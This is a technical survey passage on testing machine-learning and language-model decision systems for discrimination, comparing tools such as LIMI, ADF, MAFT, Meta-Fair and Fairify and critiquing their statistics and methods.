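Latent Imitator (LIMI), the tool by Xiao and colleagues, learns what realistic applicants look like from existing records. It uses a generative adversarial network, two models trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into made-up records, and the other learns to distinguish these from real ones. Each list is a point in a *latent space*, and after training, which took 13 minutes on average, the first model can turn any point into a fairly realistic applicant.

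LIMI then searches this space instead of changing attributes directly:

1. It generates a million applicants from random points and runs the system under test on them.
2. It keeps the points where the system's confidence in its decision is at least 70%, and fits a flat boundary between approvals and denials.
3. It moves each of the million points straight to this boundary, and adds one point a short distance away on either side. The extra points help because the flat boundary only approximates the real one.
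4. It turns the three points into applicants and runs paired tests on them until one fails.

Applicants near the boundary are the most likely to fail because even a small effect of race can reverse their decisions. If *w* is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, and *w* · *z* + *b* = 0 on the boundary, then step 3 moves a point *z* to

*z*₀ = *z* − (*w* · *z* + *b*)*w*.

One calculation replaces the step-by-step search that other tools use. With a random boundary instead of the fitted one, the average number of cases found in the census data fell from 56,637 to 8,418.

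In one-hour tests on neural networks, LIMI found about 150,000 discriminatory instances on average, three times as many as ExpGA. Xiao and colleagues also scored how closely each tool's test cases matched the original records, with 100% being a perfect match. They compared the distribution of each attribute and the relationships between pairs of attributes.

| Tool | Lowest score | Highest score |
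|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 80% | 83% |
| Three white-box tools that use gradients | 63% | 74% |
| Aequitas | 46% | 69% |
| ExpGA | 41% | 65% |
| SG | 42% | 55% |

The score describes a whole set of cases, so 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the applicants could exist. A set with realistic averages and correlations can still contain a few impossible applicants. A tester also shouldn't expect 100%, because the people a model treats unequally may differ from the population as a whole.

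LIMI also depends on enough data. On the German credit data, with only 600 records, its boundary predicted the neural network's decisions much less accurately than on the larger datasets. Although the applicants it generates preserve the correlation between race and district, LIMI still switches only the protected attribute, so it would find no discrimination in the race-blind program.

### Choosing which attributes to change

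CausalFT, the 2025 method by Du and Chen, keeps a search from changing the protected attribute and one attribute causally linked to it. The choice of the second attribute matters because attributes interact. In a neural network trained on the census data, the effect of age on the prediction depended strongly on marital status but hardly at all on education.

CausalFT first runs LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers a diagram of causes and effects from data, on the training records. It then finds the attributes that the protected attribute seems to affect directly and that lead to the outcome, and picks the one with the largest estimated effect. For race in a law school dataset, it picked the score on the LSAT, the admissions test, which had an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next attribute.

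CausalFT uses the looser definition of a discriminatory pair, which allows the members to differ in both attributes, only during the search. Afterwards, it tries to repair such pairs by finding a real record that differs from one member only in the protected attribute and gets a different decision. If there is none, it counts the case as a failure.

In tests for gender discrimination on a neural network trained on the census data, six existing tools produced 2,812 usable pairs on average. CausalFT raised this to 4,590. Of these, 683 needed repair, and CausalFT repaired 512.

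The improvements in hit rate were often small. On another network tested for the same kind of discrimination, SG's hit rate rose from 22.6% to 24.8%, while ExpGA's fell from 26.7% to 24.9%. CausalFT's success in 93% of comparisons is also less informative than it sounds, because two of the three measures were group gaps among the generated inputs. As the race-blind program shows, a gap among generated inputs can differ greatly from the gap among real applicants.

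Choosing the attribute by causal effect gave better results than choosing it by correlation in 64% of comparisons and similar results in another 34%. However, the causal diagrams are doubtful. The one for the census data shows age affecting gender through marital status, which is impossible. CausalFT may work because it picks attributes that interact with the protected one, whether or not the diagrams are correct.

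### Whether impossible cases matter

Chockler and Halpern argue that a regulator should care only about combinations of inputs that occur among real applicants. This also makes the task manageable, because a system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2^1000 possible combinations, far more than there will ever be applicants.

Another of their examples, which they use to make a different point, shows how an impossible applicant can mislead a fairness test. All women in the example have low salaries and low impulsivity, and all men have high salaries and high impulsivity. A bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. If the regulator allows salary as an input, the test keeps a woman's low salary fixed and changes her gender, which also makes her impulsivity high. The bank would reject the resulting man, so its system fails the test even though no such man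 exists and the bank approves every real applicant.

Galhotra and colleagues warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair of applicants who differ only in the protected attribute but get different outputs proves that the program uses that attribute, even if the applicants are unrealistic. This may be all a tester needs to know if the rule forbids any use of race. Many odd combinations of attributes are also rare rather than impossible, and a bank's customers change over time.

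A test case that could never occur is still poor evidence of harm. A model's output for a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience depends on how the model extrapolates from very different people, and may be weak evidence of how it treats real people.

Removing unrealistic cases doesn't necessarily make a model look fairer, though. Xiao and colleagues tested a neural network on both random inputs and the original census records. Changing race reversed the decision for 7.1% of the random inputs and 16.3% of the records, and changing age reversed it for 10.7% and 26.9%. As in the SG experiments, random inputs understated how often these attributes affected decisions for the people in the data.

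Realistic cases may also be more useful for repairing a model. After retraining with LIMI's cases, the shares for race fell to 2.5% of random inputs and 8.6% of records. After retraining with ExpGA's cases, they barely changed (6.9% and 16.0%). LIMI's cases also lie closer to the decision boundary, so realism may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

A bank with its own records can measure the effect on its applicants directly. With two races, paired tests on 10,000 past applicants take 20,000 runs, far fewer than the million in LIMI's first step. If no pair fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate among similar applicants is about 0.03%, regardless of how many failures a search tool has found among impossible applicants. Those failures are still a reason to look for the same fault among people who might apply.

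## Paired tests on language models

A tester can reach a language model through an *API*, an interface for sending prompts and reading replies. This requires only black-box access, but a prompt is free text, so the tester has no short list of attributes and values from which to build test cases. The tester also has to convey attributes such as race or sex in words. A phrase such as "a Muslim entrepreneur" states the attribute directly, while a first name only suggests it and may also suggest age or class.

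The biggest change is that the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a word other than the most probable one. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, notes that answers can vary even at very low temperatures because of the software and hardware that run the model.

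### Why one changed answer proves little

Suppose an employer asks a language model whether to interview a candidate, and the model answers yes in 70% of runs. If the employer sends the same prompt twice, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of a yes followed by a no and the same chance of the reverse, so the two answers disagree 42% of the time although nothing about the candidate has changed.

A tester changes the candidate's name from one common among green people to one common among purple people, and runs each version once. Even if the name has no effect, the answers will differ 42% of the time. The tester therefore needs an *identical-prompt control*, which compares repeated runs of the same version.

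| Yes rate, green name | Yes rate, purple name | Two green runs disagree | Two purple runs disagree | A green and a purple run disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% | 60% | 42% | 48% | 46% |
| 70% | 80% | 42% | 32% | 38% |
| 70% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 54% |

In the third row, the name changes the yes rate, yet the two versions disagree less often than two runs of the green version. A control that uses only one version can therefore hide a real effect. With a control for each version, and yes rates of *p* and *q*, the disagreement rate between versions exceeds the average of the two controls by (*p* − *q*)². A gap of 10 percentage points in the yes rates adds only one percentage point of disagreement, which is very hard to detect.

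Comparing the yes rates directly works much better. The tester needs about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 70% and 60% at 95% confidence, and about 40 runs of each for the gap between 70% and 40%. A discriminatory instance is now an input for which changing the protected attribute changes the *probability* of a favourable decision. Themis's cache would make this impossible to measure because it stores one answer per input.

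A tester who only wants the average gap can spread the runs over many prompts. With 1,000 applications, each sent once with each name, the margin of error is about four percentage points when the yes rates are near 70%. But effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so the tester still has to run each application repeatedly to find out which ones the name affects.

Real models differ widely in how much their answers vary. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models 448 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, Llama 3 gave its most common answer in 73% of runs and Gemma 3 in 99.65%. If answers split 73–27 between two options, two runs would disagree 39% of the time, close to the example above. The same calculation gives less than 1% for Gemma 3, so each model needs its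 own control.

Boufaied and colleagues repeated tests for only a sample of their 8,112 questions, because repeating them all would have taken 973,440 calls. They were extending an earlier study, but had to replace four of its six models because these were deprecated or inaccessible. A provider might also update a model partway through a test, so alternating between the two versions of the prompts is safer than running all of one version first.

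### Questions with a known answer

The 8,112 questions come from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Each question describes two people who differ in race and in either gender or socioeconomic status, and asks, for example, which of them was trying to buy drugs. In half the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The model replies with a single letter, which a program can check without having to interpret wording.

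When the text didn't contain the answer, Llama 3 chose "unknown" for only 24% of questions about race and gender, while each of the other five models did so for at least 99%. For questions about race and status, Llama 3 chose "unknown" 46% of the time and each of the others at least 82%.

When the text contained the answer, all six models did better on questions about race and status if the correct answer fitted a stereotype (72% to 80% correct) than if it contradicted one (58% to 67%). For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern in five of the six models. The race and gender result is doubtful because, for every model, the accuracy they list for answers that contradict a stereotype is identical to a separate bias score to two decimals, which a copying error could explain.

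In the repeated runs, a question counted against a model if even one of the model's 20 answers was a stereotyped mistake. All 112 questions that implied wrongdoing and lacked an answer counted against Llama 3, and none counted against Claude Sonnet 4. This rule magnifies rare errors, because a model that makes such a mistake in 3% of runs has a 46% chance of making it at least once in 20.

### Metamorphic relations and how testers write prompts

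Most requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so testers rely on metamorphic relations, which are rules about how outputs should relate to each other. The paired test is one example. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes other relations used to test LLaMA and GPT, including adding or removing words, shuffling them and paraphrasing the prompt. The researchers refined these relations according to how well they revealed faults in pilot experiments. This helps to find failures, but it means the failure rate measures how often the chosen tests expose faults rather than how common faults are.

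The simplest way to generate prompts is to fill in templates, which are fixed sentences with a gap for the group. A grammar produces more varied prompts by combining interchangeable sentence parts according to rules. ASTRAEA, a 2022 tool from a team that included two of Aequitas's developers, uses a grammar.

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) expands 15 templates with methods from ordinary software testing. It divides the possible values into classes, mutates the prompts and includes values at the edges of each range. In an experiment with 7,000 tests, it reports fault rates of 73% for GPT-4.0 and 69% for LLaMA-3.0. A classifier judged the tone of one response per test, so these rates include any changes in tone that happened by chance.

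A third option is to have a language model write the prompts, which gives more natural and varied wording but can also introduce mistakes.

### Meta-Fair: a model as judge

Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Fair*, used GPT-4o mini to write 3,350 pairs of prompts based on 14 metamorphic relations. The pairs covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. The researchers ran every pair on 11 models, 36,850 tests in total. For ten of the relations, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the answers showed bias. For the other four, they used fixed rules, such as a difference of at least three points on a five-point scale.

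Overall, 29% of the tests showed bias by these criteria, ranging from 21% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 47% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied more across relations than across models. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged pairs that human reviewers confirmed, excluding invalid tests.

| Relation | Example | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | the aspirations of a child, or of a child from a poor family | 85% | 100% |
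| Add an attribute | key skills of an engineer, or of a Catholic engineer | 42% | 98% |
| Reuse a ranked answer | whether tips for a pansexual athlete suit any athlete | 20% | 74% |
| Change a name | business advice for Khadija, or for Teresa | 14% | 87% |
| Ask for a score | how reliable a homeless person is, or a landlord | 3% | 92% |

The third relation was meant to reduce the effect of chance by asking the model only to confirm or reject its earlier answer. The relation's verdicts were more stable than those on open questions in related tests, but reviewers rejected more of them.

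Romero-Arjona and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. First, two people labelled 470 pairs and found 35% of them biased. On the seven relations that compare two answers, 76% of the pairs Llama 3.3 flagged were biased, and it flagged 67% of the biased pairs.

The second check gave an apparently better result, an average precision of 92% on 670 flagged pairs, but that figure excludes 86 invalid tests. Some of the generated prompts had changed the question, for instance by asking for personal development tips "from a Taoist perspective", and some models mistook names such as Krishna and Moses for religious figures. Both reviewers independently confirmed bias in only 80% of all 670 pairs. They saw only pairs that the tool had already flagged, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

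Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) therefore recommends using a judge from a different family. Meta-Fair's results show no consistent favouritism. Of the two Llama models it tested, one had the highest rate of bias and the other the second-lowest.

Romero-Arjona and colleagues measured the effect of chance by running 134 pairs ten times on each model and calculating the entropy of the verdicts. Entropy is 0 if all ten verdicts on a pair agree, 0.47 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. The average was 0.15 for o3-mini but above 0.43 for three small models, which means many verdicts could change on a second run.

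These repeats show how stable the verdicts are, but not whether the protected attribute caused them. In one flagged pair, a model suggested photography as a hobby for William and baking for Isabella. This fits a stereotype, but the model might also suggest baking to William on another run. Giving the judge two answers to the William prompt, without telling it that the prompts were identical, would show how often it mistakes random variation for bias.

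### When the measure decides the result

Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) replace the judge with a similarity score in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their tool, CAFFE, starts from 1,508 stereotypes, such as the idea that gay men are emotionally fragile. GPT-4o mini wrote 12 pairs of prompts per stereotype for each of three tasks: answering questions, analysing sentiment and detecting toxic text. They ran all 54,288 pairs on GPT-4o mini, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and counted a pair as a failure if the similarity of its answers was below 0.9.

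The failure rates ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini on questions to 99% for LLaMA 2 on sentiment. But in a preliminary test on 10,858 pairs, the failure rate depended heavily on the similarity measure. Under latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by which words tend to occur together, between 75% and 93% of the pairs failed, depending on the model. Under a measure based on the language model BERT, fewer than 10% failed at the same threshold.

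Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs, but a measure can flag more pairs simply by raising more false alarms. The same problem affects their comparison of CAFFE with METAL, an earlier tool. On toxic text, CAFFE failed 94% of LLaMA 2's pairs and METAL about 32%, but without a false-alarm rate these figures don't show which tool is more accurate. The researchers report no control with identical prompts, which could have supplied that rate.

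*A Fuzzing-Based Framework for Automated Ethical Risk Detection in Large Language Models* (Vasconcelos and Canedo, 2026) comes closer to having a control. It tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek in Brazilian Portuguese. Of the prompt pairs that differed in gender, ethnicity or age, 79% failed, compared with 70% of the pairs that differed only in details that shouldn't matter, such as hobbies, food or pets. The model's decision itself changed in at least 478 of the 1,080 pairs with irrelevant details, or 44%.

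Most of the 79% may therefore have little to do with protected attributes. The nine-point difference isn't a clean estimate of discrimination either, because the two sets used different scenarios and slightly different thresholds. The median similarity, which doesn't depend on the thresholds, also differed little between the sets. It was 0.804 for pairs that differed in a protected attribute and 0.831 for the others.

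Vasconcelos and Canedo acknowledge that natural variation could explain the 79%, but favour unequal treatment as the explanation because most of these failures came from a measure of meaning, which is less sensitive to wording. This argument is weak because the median of 0.804 is barely above their pass mark of 0.80, so small random differences could push many pairs below it.

### Which ideas carry over from tabular data

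Comparing two answers still helps detect bias. In the Meta-Fair study, nine judge models found 83% of biased pairs on average when they were given both prompts and both answers, but only 40% when they were given one prompt and its answer. Comparison also produced more false alarms, and the share of bias reports that were correct fell from 74% to 58%.

Testers can still combine protected attributes. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 479,066 test cases by adding attributes to existing ones, for example changing "female employee" to "older female employee". They tested ten models and counted how many correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became correct. Answers changed in both directions even when overall accuracy hardly moved, and the ranking of the models depended on which attributes were combined.

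Such counts also need a control. If a model answers each question correctly in 90% of runs, rerunning the same questions will turn 10% of its correct answers wrong and 90% of its wrong answers correct.

Testers can no longer try every protected value, because there is no complete list of names and phrases that indicate a group. Asking a language model for examples is a poor substitute. When Romero-Arjona and colleagues asked GPT-4o and other models to suggest attributes, the models repeatedly gave the same few, such as "non-binary" and "bisexual", so the researchers compiled a catalogue from other sources.

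Testing for exact equality also fails for open-ended answers. METAL's rule counts any difference in wording as bias, and it flagged every pair it was applied to in the Meta-Fair data. A program can still check equality when the answers are letters, scores or yes-or-no, but the tester should compare how often each answer occurs.

Aequitas's steps of plus or minus 1 have no direct equivalent either, since changing one word can alter the whole question. A directed search can instead paraphrase prompts that have already revealed a difference, or spend more of its runs on relations that often reveal one. But if it counts a single changed answer as a success, it will favour prompts whose answers vary from run to run. Two runs of the same prompt disagree most often when the yes rate is 50%, in which case they differ half the time. The tester should therefore rerun each version of every case the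 search finds many times, and compare only the new answers.

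## What access to the model's internals adds

Almost all the methods so far run the system and compare its outputs. A tester who also has the model's internals, such as a network's weights or the trees in a random forest, can calculate which changes to an applicant's data would bring a decision closer to flipping, which speeds up the search for discriminatory instances. The tester can also prove that part or all of the input space contains no such instances, which random paired tests can't do.

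### What a gradient shows

A very small neural network for loan decisions has three inputs: race (0 for green, 1 for purple), savings (brackets 0 to 9) and years in the current job (0 to 9). It has two neurons and computes a score:

first neuron = max(0, savings − 2 · race − 3)

second neuron = max(0, years)

score = first neuron + 0.2 · second neuron − 2.9

The network approves anyone with a score above zero. It uses neurons called ReLUs, which output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise output that total. A ReLU is *active* when its output is above zero.

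A purple applicant needs savings two brackets higher than an otherwise identical applicant of another race to get the same outcome. Race therefore decides the outcome in brackets 6 and 7 for people with less than five years in the job, and in brackets 5 and 6 for everyone else. These discriminatory instances make up 20% of possible applicants.

The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. For a green applicant with savings of 9 and two years in the job, one more savings bracket adds 1 to the score and one more year adds 0.2, so lowering her savings is the quickest way to bring her close to a denial. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks, calculates the whole gradient in one pass from the output back to the inputs, even when the network has thousands of weights and nobody could work out the gradient by looking at them.

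### ADF's global and local phases

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* presents Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which adapts a technique for fooling image classifiers. That technique uses the gradient to push one input across the decision boundary. A fairness test needs two inputs, such as an applicant and a counterpart who differs only in a protected attribute, to fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The two may be so close together that they cross it at the same time, so ADF uses the gradients of both.

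The global phase starts from a training record and repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. It runs a paired test with every protected value. If the test fails, the applicant becomes a seed for the local phase.
2. Otherwise, it picks the counterpart whose output differs most from the applicant's.
3. It calculates a gradient for each of the two. ADF uses the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error.
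4. It finds the unprotected attributes for which both gradients have the same sign, and moves each of them one unit in the direction that increases the loss.
5. It moves any value that is now out of range back to the nearest permitted one.

In the two-neuron network, the same steps take a pair of approved applicants to the boundary:

| Step | Savings, years | Green score | Purple score |
|---|---|---|---|
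| start | 9, 3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 8, 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7, 1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

After the second step, the network approves the green applicant and rejects the purple one. Step 4 is meant to increase the difference between the two outputs, but here the difference stays at 2 throughout. The search works because it moves the pair until the boundary lies between the two applicants.

The local phase has the opposite aim. It starts from a known case and tries to leave both decisions unchanged, so it prefers attributes with small gradients. The probability of picking an attribute is proportional to

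1 / (|*g*| + |*g*′|)

where *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the two versions for that attribute. For the pair in the last row of the table, this is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for savings and 1/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5 for years, so ADF changes the years in five steps out of six. It chooses the direction at random.

Aequitas learns a similar preference by trial and error, but it uses the same probabilities for every seed, while ADF calculates new ones for each. Many of ADF's new cases will differ from the seed only in details that the network hardly uses, a weakness that Aequitas shares.

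An example from the census data, with gender as the protected attribute, shows both phases. The first global step changed five attributes of a real person and produced a discriminatory instance. One change was larger than intended because the person's country had the code 100, which means "missing", and step 5 turned it into 39, the highest valid code. The local phase then gave working hours a 61% chance of being the next attribute to change. Lowering them from 41 to 40 a week produced a second discriminatory instance.

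ADF can also test text classifiers by replacing words with similar ones, but this works less cleanly than with tabular data. In one example, ADF replaced the name of one ethnic group with the name of another, treating it as an ordinary word even though ethnicity was the protected attribute. Gradients also made less difference near known cases. On classifiers that label comments as toxic, 92% of the texts from ADF's local phase were discriminatory instances, compared with 83% of those made by replacing words at random.

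### The original comparisons with Aequitas and SG

The ADF experiments used six-layer networks trained on census, credit and bank marketing data. The table gives the results for gender in the census data. In the local phase, all three tools started from the same seeds.

| | Aequitas | SG | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases from 1,000 attempts in the global phase | 37 | 54 | 334 |
| Cases per seed in the local phase, out of 1,000 attempts | 189 | 210 | 321 |

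Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory instances as Aequitas, with an average hit rate of 41% compared with 18%. Most of the gain came from the global phase, which fits the later finding by Quan and colleagues that improving this phase helps more consistently. Gradients do not explain all of the gain, because ADF started from training records and Aequitas from random inputs, and in the SG experiments training records were more often discriminatory.

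ADF also found 6.5 times as many cases as SG in 500 seconds. Here the hit rates were almost the same (42.8% and 41.5%), so ADF's advantage was speed. It tested 6.6 times as many inputs because calculating a gradient takes much less time than fitting a LIME tree and calling a solver. The SG code wasn't public, so the comparison used a reimplementation. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both the gradient methods and the black-box tools have since improved.

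### EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE

EIDIG, a 2021 successor to ADF, keeps the two phases and makes three changes, which *MAFT* describes. One is to use the gradient of the predicted probability instead of the loss, which shortens the calculation. Another is to recalculate the gradients only every few steps in the local phase, because they seldom change much between neighbouring applicants.

The third change is *momentum* in the global phase. EIDIG adds half of the previous running total to each new gradient and follows the sign of the result. If three successive gradients for savings are 1, 1 and −0.5, the running totals are 1, 1.5 and 0.25. The last is still positive, so the search continues in the same direction even though the gradient has reversed. Momentum can therefore carry the search out of a *local optimum*, a point where every small step seems to make things worse although a better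 region lies further away.

*NeuronFair* (2021) presents a search guided by the neurons that react most strongly to the protected attribute. The search took 49% as long as ADF on average and 79% as long as EIDIG. It also works on images and other data in which the protected attribute isn't a separate input.

DICE, the tool in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), measures in bits how much protected information a decision uses, then looks for the part of the network responsible. It forces one neuron at a time to be active or inactive and measures how much the discrimination changes. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari used the same technique on their own census network and found that the second layer was the most sensitive, which matches the earlier result from DICE.

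No black-box method can locate a fault in this way, but locating the neuron doesn't necessarily provide a repair. In the two-neuron network, DICE's technique would identify the first neuron, because forcing it to zero gives green and purple applicants equal scores. But forcing that neuron to zero would also make the network reject everybody, because the same neuron carries the information about savings.

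### Where gradients fail

A gradient is useful only if small changes in the input change the output. A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits. ADF and its successors therefore can't search random forests or boosted trees, which are very common in credit and insurance.

Neural networks can have the same problem for some inputs. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* lists vanishing gradients (gradients close to zero) and local optima as weaknesses of both ADF and EIDIG. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron is inactive for both versions of an applicant with savings of 3 or less. The gradient for savings is then zero, so a search like ADF's can change only the years. The search gets stuck because even nine years in the job leave the score at −1.1.

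At savings of 4, the search fails for a different reason. The neuron is active for the green version and inactive for the purple one, so the two gradients differ and the search again doesn't change savings. It can't succeed from brackets 0 to 4, which cover half of all possible applicants, although the nearest discriminatory instances may be only one or two brackets away. A real network has many more neurons, so the relevant ones are less likely to all be inactive at once. Starting from many different records also helps.

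### Estimating the gradient from queries

MAFT makes it possible to measure how much the true gradient is worth. It copies EIDIG's search but doesn't use the network's weights. Instead, it estimates the gradient for attribute *i* from the change in output when that attribute increases by a small amount *h*:

*gᵢ* ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h* · *eᵢ*) − *f*(*x*)] / *h*

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's predicted probability for applicant *x*, and *eᵢ* has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. For simplicity, this example uses the two-neuron network's score instead of a probability. A green applicant with savings of 8 and one year in the job scores 2.3. Raising savings by one bracket gives 3.3, and adding one more year in the job instead gives 2.5. With *h* = 1, the estimated gradient is therefore (1, 0.2), which equals the true gradient.

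Estimating a gradient over *n* attributes takes *n* + 1 queries, so an applicant described by 13 attributes requires 14. Each step needs the gradients for both versions of the applicant, which brings the total to 28 queries. MAFT sends the altered applicants through the network as a batch, so each step takes only two passes, regardless of the number of attributes. Batching saves time on the tester's own computer, but the network still has to score every applicant in the batch.

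In the experiments described in *MAFT*, results were stable for values of *h* from just above 0.00001 up to 10, although the hit rate fell at 10. Values of 0.000001 or less gave poor results because rounding errors hid the change in output. *MAFT* recommends a value of 1, the smallest possible change in an attribute that takes whole numbers.

A step of 1 can detect an effect that the exact gradient misses. For a purple applicant with savings of 5, the first neuron is inactive and the gradient for savings is zero. Raising savings by one bracket activates the neuron, so MAFT's estimate of the gradient is 1.

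MAFT and EIDIG performed about equally well on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, covering seven datasets. MAFT found 5.6% more discriminatory instances and was 16% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. MAFT's estimated gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the true ones, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in most of the tests (1 is a perfect match).

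For small networks trained on tabular data, the true gradient hardly improves the search once the tester has the predicted probabilities. Its main benefit is reducing the number of queries. The local phase in these experiments could take up to a million steps. With 13 attributes, a protected attribute with two values and gradients re-estimated every five steps, a search of that length would need about 7.6 million queries. On a website that answers one query a second, this would take 88 days, including 65 spent estimating gradients.

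MAFT also needs the model's output probabilities. If a website returns only "approve" or "deny", a small change to the input usually leaves the decision the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. *MAFT* suggests treating the decision as a probability of 0 or 1 in this case, but calls this a coarse solution.

Some later papers misclassify MAFT. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, for example, list it with ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE as a white-box method that uses gradients or neurons inside the model. MAFT gets all its information about the model from outputs, although it uses training records as starting points, which makes it white-box in the broadest sense.

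### Giving the solver the network itself

A search that finds no discrimination may have tested the wrong inputs. Proving that there is none requires a solver and constraints that describe the network itself rather than a surrogate. A tester who has the network's weights can write those constraints.

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, do this for ReLU networks. Their tool, Fairify, gives the solver two copies of the network with the same unprotected attributes and different protected ones. For the two-neuron network, the solver has to find values of savings and years, and two different values of race, *r* and *r*′, such that

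score(*r*, savings, years) > 0 and score(*r*′, savings, years) < 0

or the reverse. Most networks finish by converting the score to a probability. Fairify leaves this out because the probability is above 50% exactly when the score is above zero.

The ReLUs make the query hard to solve. Each one is either active or inactive, and the solver may have to check both states, so a network with *n* neurons can have up to 2^*n* cases. The query also contains two copies of the network. Biswas and Rajan gave a standard solver 30 hours for each of 25 networks, and it reached an answer for only one.

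Fairify makes the problem smaller by dividing the input space into regions and simplifying the network in each. It calculates the lowest and highest totals that each neuron can receive from inputs in the region. If the highest is zero or less, the neuron is always inactive and Fairify removes it. If the lowest is above zero, the neuron is always active and Fairify replaces the ReLU with a plain sum. The table shows this for the example's first neuron, with the savings brackets divided into three regions.

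| Savings | Total received by the first neuron | Simplification | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −5 to 0 | remove the neuron | no solution |
| 4 to 6 | −1 to 3 | none | violation, such as savings 6, years 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 2 to 6 | remove the ReLU | violation, such as savings 7, years 0 |

In the first region, the simplified network no longer uses race, so the proof is immediate. The answer "no solution" means that no pair of applicants in that region gets different decisions because of race. Fairify needs this answer for every region to certify the whole network, but a single violation shows that the network discriminates. If the solver runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the region contains violations.

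If a region is still unknown after 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unimportant. Some other input might activate these neurons, so the result applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy the reduced network so that the guarantee holds.

### What Fairify found

The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons and came mostly from Kaggle, a website where people share models and data. Biswas and Rajan report that Fairify "verified" 19 of them within 30 minutes each, meaning that it reached an answer, and in all 19 cases it found that the network discriminates. With smaller regions and twice the time, Fairify found violations in three more and left the other three undecided, so it certified none of the 25 as fair.

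It also left most of the input space unexamined in the harder cases. It divided the census data into 16,000 regions, and for one network with 71 neurons it tried 23 of them before time ran out. It found violations in 16 of those 23, which is enough to show that the network discriminates but reveals little about where else it does so.

Fairify did much better on some small networks. For one with 24 neurons, trained on the credit data, it resolved all 201 regions and found violations by sex in two. A developer could start looking for the cause in those two, knowing that the other 199 contain none. But the share of regions with a violation can differ from the share of discriminatory inputs, because a region counts as having a violation even if it contains a single discriminatory input. In the two-neuron example, two of the three regions contain violations, although only 20% of applicants are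 discriminatory instances.

The solver considers every combination of inputs that the schema allows, however unlikely. One violation that Fairify found involved an 89-year-old who worked 59 hours a week. Biswas and Rajan let the user limit the question to a target group, such as salespeople with at least a high school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A tester could also add constraints, such as a minimum age for starting work, to exclude some of the impossible applicants discussed earlier.

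Users can also set Fairify a stricter test, which treats two people as similar even if they differ slightly in an unprotected attribute, for example by up to five years of age. But if a decision depends on a continuous attribute, there will always be two similar people on opposite sides of the cut-off. Zhao and colleagues point out that this makes violations inevitable, so they count only decisions in which the model's confidence is high.

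Even a complete proof has the same blind spot as a paired test, so the race-blind loan program would pass.

### Running symbolic execution on the network

PyFair, the 2025 tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, also joins two copies of the network but explores them one path at a time. The joined network, called a *dual network*, takes one set of unprotected attributes and two sets of protected ones, and outputs 1 if the copies disagree.

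PyFair then applies symbolic execution to the dual network. The conditions on each path specify which ReLUs were active, and PyFair negates them one at a time to reach new paths. It continues until the output is 1 or no unexplored paths remain.

Unlike SG's approximate paths, PyFair's come from the network itself, so exploring all of them without finding a disagreement proves that the network never discriminates. The proof holds only if PyFair finishes the search and the constraints describe the network and its permitted inputs exactly. It also covers the network only as a mathematical formula. A computer running the network rounds its calculations, which could in principle change a decision when the score is extremely close to zero.

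The PyFair experiments tested the proof procedure on five credit networks made fair by setting the weights on the protected attribute to zero. Anyone inspecting those weights could see that the attribute had no effect. With a limit of 1,800 seconds, PyFair proved two of the networks fair, one with 24 neurons in 40 seconds and one with 23 neurons in 1,798 seconds. It timed out on the three larger networks, which had 64 to 138 neurons.

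PyFair was more successful at finding violations. It found a violation in 15 of 17 networks when several protected attributes could change at once, although the time ranged from 10 seconds to more than 11 hours.

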